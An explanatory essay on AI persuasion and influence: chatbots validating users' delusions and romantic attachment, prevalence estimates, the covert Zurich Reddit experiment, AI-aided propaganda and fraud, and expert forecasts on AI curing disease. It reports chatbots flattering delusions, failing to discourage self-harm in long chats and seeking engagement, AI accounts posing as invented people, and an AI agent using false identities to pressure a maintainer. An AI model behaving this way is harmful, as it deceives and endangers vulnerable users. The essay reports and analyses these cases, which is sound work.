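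The chatbots also reinforced romantic attachment. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. After a romantic message from either side, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they did after other messages. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to become romantic.

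These logs show in detail how a delusion can grow, but they can't show how often it happens, because many of the participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The researchers also had no comparison group of users who stayed well, and the chatbots may have flattered those users just as much.

In *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers tested whether newer models behave better. They took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of these users and had other models reply to the users' real messages. Another AI judged whether each reply showed signs of delusion, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious.

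| Model | Replies showing delusional behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

The original figure is misleadingly high because the researchers chose stretches where the chatbot behaved badly. Comparing GPT-4o's second attempt with GPT-5.4 is fairer and still shows a large improvement. So companies can reduce this behaviour a great deal, though newer models weren't better in every respect.

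Longer conversations made several problems worse. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, 30.0% of replies failed to discourage self-harm, and that share rose to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. Safety tests that use only short conversations would therefore underestimate the risk to the people who talk to a model most.

### What doctors have seen

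Psychiatrists' case reports usually describe a chatbot as one influence among several. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose drug use brought on a psychosis. The doctors concluded that the chatbot had affected the patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment but wasn't the primary cause.

It can also be hard to tell whether chatbot use sustains a delusion or results from the illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media contained coded messages guiding him on a mission. After six weeks on medication he had improved only a little, and he had begun spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have sustained the delusion, but psychosis also makes people withdraw from their friends, and someone who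 has withdrawn may turn to a chatbot for company.

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that heavy chatbot use by a vulnerable person and the chatbot's flattery and false claims together contribute to delusions. That is plausible, but *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, cautions that the existing reports can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. In the largest collection of cases, Olsen and colleagues searched psychiatrists' notes and found only 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot might have harmed.

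### Small shares of a very large number

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

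ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so these shares come to about

0.0007 × 800 million = 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent.

With a billion users, the same shares would be 700,000 and 1.5 million people. If a chatbot made things worse for only one in 100 of the people with signs of psychosis or mania, it would harm thousands of people a week.

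OpenAI's estimates are uncertain because the symptoms are rare. If 300 of every million users have them, a detector that finds 90% of these cases but wrongly flags one in 2,000 other users would flag 270 people correctly and about 500 by mistake per million users. Nearly two-thirds of the people flagged would be false positives. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

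Even perfect estimates wouldn't show that ChatGPT had caused anything. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so a random group of 800 million people would include more than 2.5 million who do. Psychosis starts in about 27 of every 100,000 people each year. Among 800 million users, that would be about 4,000 new cases a week even if chatbots had no effect. Some of these people would have been talking to ChatGPT when they fell ill, and some of their logs would look alarming.

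To estimate how much chatbots contribute to psychosis, researchers could check whether it has become more common among the age groups that took up chatbots fastest, or compare heavy users with similar people who don't use chatbots. A company could get better evidence by giving a less flattering version to a random half of its users, which would be ethical if the company had good reason to think that version was safer.

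Sharma and colleagues' study covers what the AI did as well as how the user seemed. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them (about one in 1,300), they found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. In 0.048%, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it.

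Claude most often contributed by validating what users already believed, and less often by inventing false information. Users mostly sought this validation and built on it. Some of the researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers could see only single conversations, so they would miss someone who acted on bad advice and never came back. The true share of people who came to harm may therefore be higher.

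### The Reddit test

The people in these cases had all chosen to talk to an AI. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested what happens when people don't know they are talking to one. From November 2024 to March 2025, they secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone whose view changes, even partly, can award a "delta" to whoever changed it.

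The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. The AI invented personal histories to suit its arguments, posing, for example, as a rape victim and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model first estimated the other person's age, gender, location and politics from their earlier posts.

In a draft paper, the researchers reported that 9% to 18% of the AI's comments earned a delta, depending on the version, compared with about 3% of people's comments. Tailoring hardly helped. The tailored version earned deltas 18% of the time and an untailored one 17%. Controlled experiments likewise found a small gain from using personal details.

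The comparison with people makes the AI look more persuasive than it is, because most human commenters are amateurs writing in their spare time, and some write only a single line. A delta can also mark a small change of mind, and everyone who posts on the forum has asked to be challenged. On the other hand, the people the AI argued with weren't paid volunteers, and the researchers said that nobody on the forum had accused the accounts of being AI.

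The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it was over. When the moderators announced it in April 2025, members were furious, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish. Outsiders therefore can't check the results properly, which makes them weaker evidence than the controlled experiments that also found AI more persuasive than people. The results still suggest that an AI can pass as a person among people who argue online for fun.

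### Propaganda and fraud

Propagandists seem to have gained more from AI's speed than from its persuasive skill. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models for tasks such as writing and translating posts. None seemed to have gained much of an audience by using AI, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. OpenAI has an interest in reporting that the campaigns had little effect, and its report couldn't include campaigns it had failed to notice.

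Researchers at Clemson University studied a Russia-linked website that started using OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2023 to rewrite news articles. Its output more than doubled. When the researchers showed readers articles from before and after the change, the newer ones were about as persuasive as the older ones.

Reach often matters more than persuasiveness because it varies much more. If a post persuades 1% of its readers and 500 people read it, it persuades five. Making it twice as persuasive would win over five more, but if five million people read the original, it would persuade 50,000. An AI can write a better post in seconds, but it can't easily make millions of people read it. That is a serious obstacle for a small campaign, but much less of one for a company or government that controls a chatbot people already use every day.

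Fraud is different because a criminal can profit from a single victim. In a 2024 experiment with 101 people, 54% of recipients clicked a link in emails that AI had researched and written for them. The click rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for ordinary junk emails. The AI was much cheaper than the experts, so a criminal could use it to target thousands of people who wouldn't have been worth an expert's time.

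AI also lets criminals impersonate people their victims already trust. In early 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong for the engineering company Arup received an email that made him suspicious. He was reassured when he joined a video call with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them AI-generated fakes, and he paid the fraudsters about $25 million. They didn't need a brilliant argument, and a phone call to the real officer would have exposed them.

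### What an average can hide

The delusion cases are a warning about relying on short experiments that report averages. Suppose months of daily conversation would completely change the beliefs of one person in 10,000 and have no effect on anyone else. The average effect would be

100 / 10,000 = 0.01 points,

which no persuasion experiment could detect. The contest between AI and expert human persuaders had 6,923 listeners, so there would be about a 50% chance that it didn't include even one such person. If it did, a conversation of a quarter of an hour probably wouldn't have revealed it. Yet among 800 million users there would be 80,000 of them.

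This makes extreme influence over a few people more plausible than the experiments alone do. But the chatbots seem mostly to have taken people further in a direction they were already going. The entrepreneur believed in his cure before ChatGPT told him about powerful forces, and Lines says it validated his belief that he was Jesus Christ. Nobody had chosen these men as targets or decided what they should believe. Flattery also works poorly for convincing people of things they don't want to believe.

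One lawsuit describes a chatbot that came closer to leading a user. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted after the boy mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. According to Focal News, the complaint says these ideas were meant to keep him engaged. Even if that is right, it describes a system that sought to hold a user's attention, with terrible consequences, rather than one that had chosen Mathias and aimed at his death.

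In the Arup case, criminals chose the target and the goal and used AI to disguise themselves. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. An AI could then try many other people, but it would have to find one who was both unusually susceptible and able to provide what it needed.

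## What experts and forecasters expect

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of AI companies and drug companies publicly disagreed about how soon AI would cure disease. Dario Amodei wrote in September that it might cure most human diseases in five to ten years. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of the American drug company Vertex, said a technology leader had told him AI would cure 90% of human disease within seven years. "That's complete BS," he told the Wall Street Journal, according to Rawat's *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases*.

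### AI executives against drug developers

Leiden was speaking from experience at Vertex, which had about 50 AI companies search its data on 10,000 compounds. None of them produced a working drug. He also led the company when, according to Vertex's *Jeffrey Leiden*, it delivered the first drugs to treat the underlying cause of cystic fibrosis and began working with CRISPR Therapeutics, a partnership that led to the sickle cell treatment.

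Leiden's test of AI is weaker evidence than it seems. By a common rule of thumb, only one in 5,000 to 10,000 of the compounds that chemists start with becomes a drug, so Vertex's collection may have contained only one or two that could. The 50 companies also searched the same data, so their failures weren't independent. Leiden's other comment, "It just doesn't work by itself" (quoted in Johnson's *Drug CEOs Balk at AI Hype on New Drugs*), is easier to defend, but it describes current tools.

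David Ricks, who runs Eli Lilly, had made a similar complaint in March, saying AI was "not particularly good" at solving biology or chemistry problems (Angelo, 2026, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*). He argues, and Marcus agrees, that this is because language models learn from human language and not from the "language" of chemistry, physics and biology. Alex Devereson of the consultancy McKinsey says, more specifically, that current models struggle to predict a drug's unintended effects elsewhere in the body, which cause about a quarter of failures in the middle and late stages of development.

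Vas Narasimhan's view is particularly useful because he runs the Swiss drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board. He rejected the five-to-ten-year forecast in an interview for the Financial Times' *Novartis rejects AI industry hopes to cure cancer* (2026). According to Newmoney's *Novartis*, a Greek account of the interview, he reasons that people understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body and far more about language and computer code, so AI has much less to learn from in biology. The 5% is a guess, but his other numbers are easier to check. Within the next decade, he expects AI to cut the average drug development time from 12 years to eight, and he hopes that 12% of drugs entering human trials will succeed instead of 8%.

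He estimates that AI could save up to two of the four years before human testing. The other two years would have to come from the trials and review, so he expects some progress there too. Of every 100 drugs entering trials, 12 would reach patients instead of eight. That is a 50% increase, whereas a tenfold increase would mean 80.

Everyone in this argument has a financial interest in it. Drug companies are worth more if drugs are hard to invent, and AI companies attract investors by promising cures. The two industries also increasingly overlap. Anthropic has bought two small biotech companies, and OpenAI bought an AI drug-discovery company in October. Eli Lilly and the chipmaker Nvidia plan to spend up to $1 billion over five years on AI research, according to wallstreet-online's *KI soll Krebs heilen*. Narasimhan's two jobs give him opposing interests, which makes him a little more believable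 than the others.

Drug companies' contracts may be better evidence of what they expect from AI than their executives' interviews. Pascal Soriot, who runs AstraZeneca, called it "a little bit of a jump" to say that AI will cure cancer. His company still agreed to pay Daphne Koller's Insitro $40 million upfront to look for treatments for liver and heart diseases, and about $1.46 billion more if the work reaches certain milestones. Less than 3% of the money is guaranteed. Drug companies often structure deals this way, but the terms would suit a buyer that thinks AI might work but isn't sure.

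### The outside critics

Koller agrees with the drug companies that the hard part is choosing what a drug should act on. They differ mainly over how much of the work AI can do. Unlike Leiden, she has built a company on the belief that AI can help with that choice. Vertex's chief scientist, David Altshuler, also prioritizes choosing the right target. In BioCentury's *Beating the odds by sticking to the serial strategy*, he says research is more likely to succeed if it sticks to causes of disease that have been documented in people.

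Gary Marcus and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue that current models lack the causal understanding of biology needed to produce breakthrough cures reliably, according to NDTV. Topol has otherwise written enthusiastically about AI in medicine. Marcus has criticised language models for years, and his reputation would suffer if they cured cancer. He thinks AI could produce such cures, but only with new kinds of system that reason better about chemistry and biology.

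Emilia Javorsky puts more of the blame on institutions. She accuses Silicon Valley of repeatedly entering healthcare without understanding "what's actually limiting medical progress", which she thinks often includes money and incentives. Marcus agrees with much of this but thinks she underrates how much a better algorithm would matter. Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to build superintelligence. Her employer also has a stake in the answer, because there is less reason to race if AI won't cure cancer soon.

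### What the disagreement is about

The two sides agree on more of the biology than their quotations suggest. In a paper, OpenAI concedes that Eroom's law, the long fall in new drugs per dollar, persisted even as DNA sequencing improved a billionfold. Narasimhan accepts that AI could speed up drug development enormously. He says his disagreement with the AI industry is about how long it will take to close the gap in knowledge about the body.

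Much of that depends on how capable AI becomes, and when. Suppose two people both think that powerful AI, if it arrived by 2029, would have a 60% chance of curing most diseases by 2039. One gives it an 80% chance of arriving by then, and the other gives it 5%. If cures on that schedule are impossible without it, their forecasts are

0.80 × 0.60 = 48%

0.05 × 0.60 = 3%.

They would sound like enemies in a newspaper, yet they agree completely about medicine.

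Expert opinion on AI is spread this widely. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, asked its expert panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist, defining it as AI that beats a top professional in every job that is mainly non-physical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, expects it in 2050. Someone who believes that has little reason to expect a country of geniuses to cure Alzheimer's by 2036. Leiden and Ricks draw their evidence from today's tools, so it doesn't settle what they would expect from a much better AI.

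### Forecasts with numbers

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the same panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), estimated what percentage of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs, or products derived from them, in 2027, 2030 and 2040. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median answers of 277 experts were 1.6%, 5% and 25%. For 2040, the median member of the public expected 15%, and the 58 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, expected 45%.

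In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a quarter of the experts thought AI-discovered drugs would earn most of the revenue by 2040, and another quarter thought the share would be less than 10%. Optimists cited high success rates in phase 1 and expected AI to become a standard tool, while pessimists cited slow approvals and ordinary results in phase 2. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers, so most of them probably know more about AI than about running a clinical trial. The superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political questions with much shorter time horizons.

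A share of sales is a poor measure of cures. If every chemist uses AI in 2040, AI-discovered drugs could earn 100% of the revenue even if medicine produces new cures no faster than it does now. One popular drug could also distort the share. If ten new drugs discovered without AI earn $1 billion each and a single AI-designed obesity pill earns $10 billion, AI's share is half.

Forecasts about cancer come closer to the claim. Most of these are from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions:

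- *When will the average survival rate of all cancers exceed 75%?* (2018) had a median answer of August 2029, from 91 forecasters, in July 2025.
- *When will there be a breakthrough in the treatment of hard-to-treat cancers?* (2018) had a median of January 2031, also from 91 forecasters, in March 2025.
- *When will the average five-year survival rate of all cancers exceed 95%?* (2024) had a median of May 2051, from 18 forecasters, in December 2024.
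- *Will age-adjusted cancer deaths per 100,000 people in the US go down* by 50% or more before 2051? In October 2024, 19 forecasters gave this a 45% chance.

On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will we get a cure for cancer before 2032?* stood at a 17% probability in April 2025. The question counts cancer as cured if 95% of patients are alive and cancer-free 18 months after diagnosis in at least four of nine rich or populous countries. This standard is easier to meet than the usual meaning of a cure because it includes patients in remission.

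American cancer death rates have been falling by roughly 1.5% a year. At that pace they would drop by about 31% in 25 years. Halving them would take a fall of 2.7% a year, so forecasters who give this a 45% chance are already allowing for a good deal of acceleration. The 95% fall that Amodei's essay imagines, if it took ten years, would need

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26% a year.

These forecasts are old and some come from fewer than 20 people, so the exact numbers are weak evidence. Five-year survival figures would also take until the 2040s to fully reflect a cure that arrived in 2036. But the gap between 2.7% and 26% is too large for this delay to explain.

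### Altman's forecast about persuasion

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post.

Altman was right about typed conversations if "superhuman" means better than the best people, as it does in chess. By 2026 AI had beaten champion debaters and professional fundraisers at changing strangers' minds, while experts still disagreed about whether any system had reached general intelligence. If "superhuman" means that people can't resist, that has not happened. Altman gave no date or definition, so his forecast was hard to get wrong. His claim that superhuman persuasion would come "well before" general intelligence is also doubtful, because AI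 improved faster at mathematics and programming than at persuasion over the same years.

Altman's worry has since changed. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview on Conversations with Tyler, he was more concerned about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover. He had good reason to be, because his company had accidentally released a model that flattered users six months earlier.

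OpenAI had moved the other way. Its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four kinds of catastrophic risk. The top level, "critical", described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, which is close to step 3 on the influence scale. OpenAI dropped the category on 15 April 2025, when it limited tracked risks to those that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and whose harm would be sudden or irreversible. It judged that persuasion didn't meet these criteria. It said it would address persuasion through rules for how its models behave, a ban on using them for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

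OpenAI's reasoning for dropping the persuasion category is partly sound. Most opinions that AI changes drift back within months, so the harm is often neither sudden nor permanent. But that doesn't hold for actions such as sending savings to a fraudster. OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o nine days after dropping the category. Keeping the category might not have helped, since a test of how well a model wins arguments could easily miss flattery.

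Google DeepMind had much the same evidence but reached the opposite conclusion about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks. Since September 2025, the dangerous abilities it tracks have included harmful manipulation, meaning the power to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour when the stakes are high.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more restrained than Altman's post. It concluded in February that, in experiments, AI-written content could change beliefs as effectively as human writing, and that people were already using AI for manipulation, though not widely. The contest with expert persuaders soon made the first finding look too cautious, but the second still fits what investigators have found about propaganda campaigns.

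### Who has been right before

Promises to cure diseases have a poor record. When President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, some supporters hoped for a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976. The American cancer death rate rose until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third. In 2003, the head of the National Cancer Institute set a goal of ending suffering and death from cancer by 2015.

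The human genome inspired similar hopes. In June 2000, when scientists announced the first draft, President Clinton said it was conceivable that his listeners' grandchildren would know cancer only as a constellation of stars. Amodei's hope that today's diseases will become as remote as scurvy is much the same. He could reply that researchers weren't clever enough to use the mass of data the genome gave them, and that AI would be. That might be right, but people who made each earlier promise also gave a reason why it was different from the ones before.

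Pessimistic medical forecasts have also been wrong. In 2020 Paul Offit, who helped invent a rotavirus vaccine, called a timeline of 12 to 18 months for a Covid-19 vaccine "ridiculously optimistic", but it took just over 11 months.

Experts have recently greatly underestimated AI progress. In 2025, LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and only 23% of the experts expected it to reach 90%. Those forecasts excluded the hardest tier, where AI was then solving fewer than one problem in ten. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. This is a good reason to distrust the panel's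 late date for AGI and to discount drug executives' claims about what AI will be unable to do in 2035.

AI progress in mathematics is limited evidence that cures will come early, because an AI can check a proof in minutes, while a treatment takes much longer to test. Even routine laboratory work has been harder for AI to improve. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, discuss a randomised trial in which novices tried molecular biology tasks with or without help from language models. About 5% of those with AI completed the main series of tasks, compared with 7% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial used models from mid-2025 and people with little training, so a professional with a newer model might gain much more.

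Predictions about persuasion have gone wrong in a similar way. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the world's most serious risk over the next two years, and expected AI to make it worse. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute looked for AI-generated falsehoods in that year's British, French and European elections. They found 27 that had gone viral, and no clear evidence that any had changed a result.
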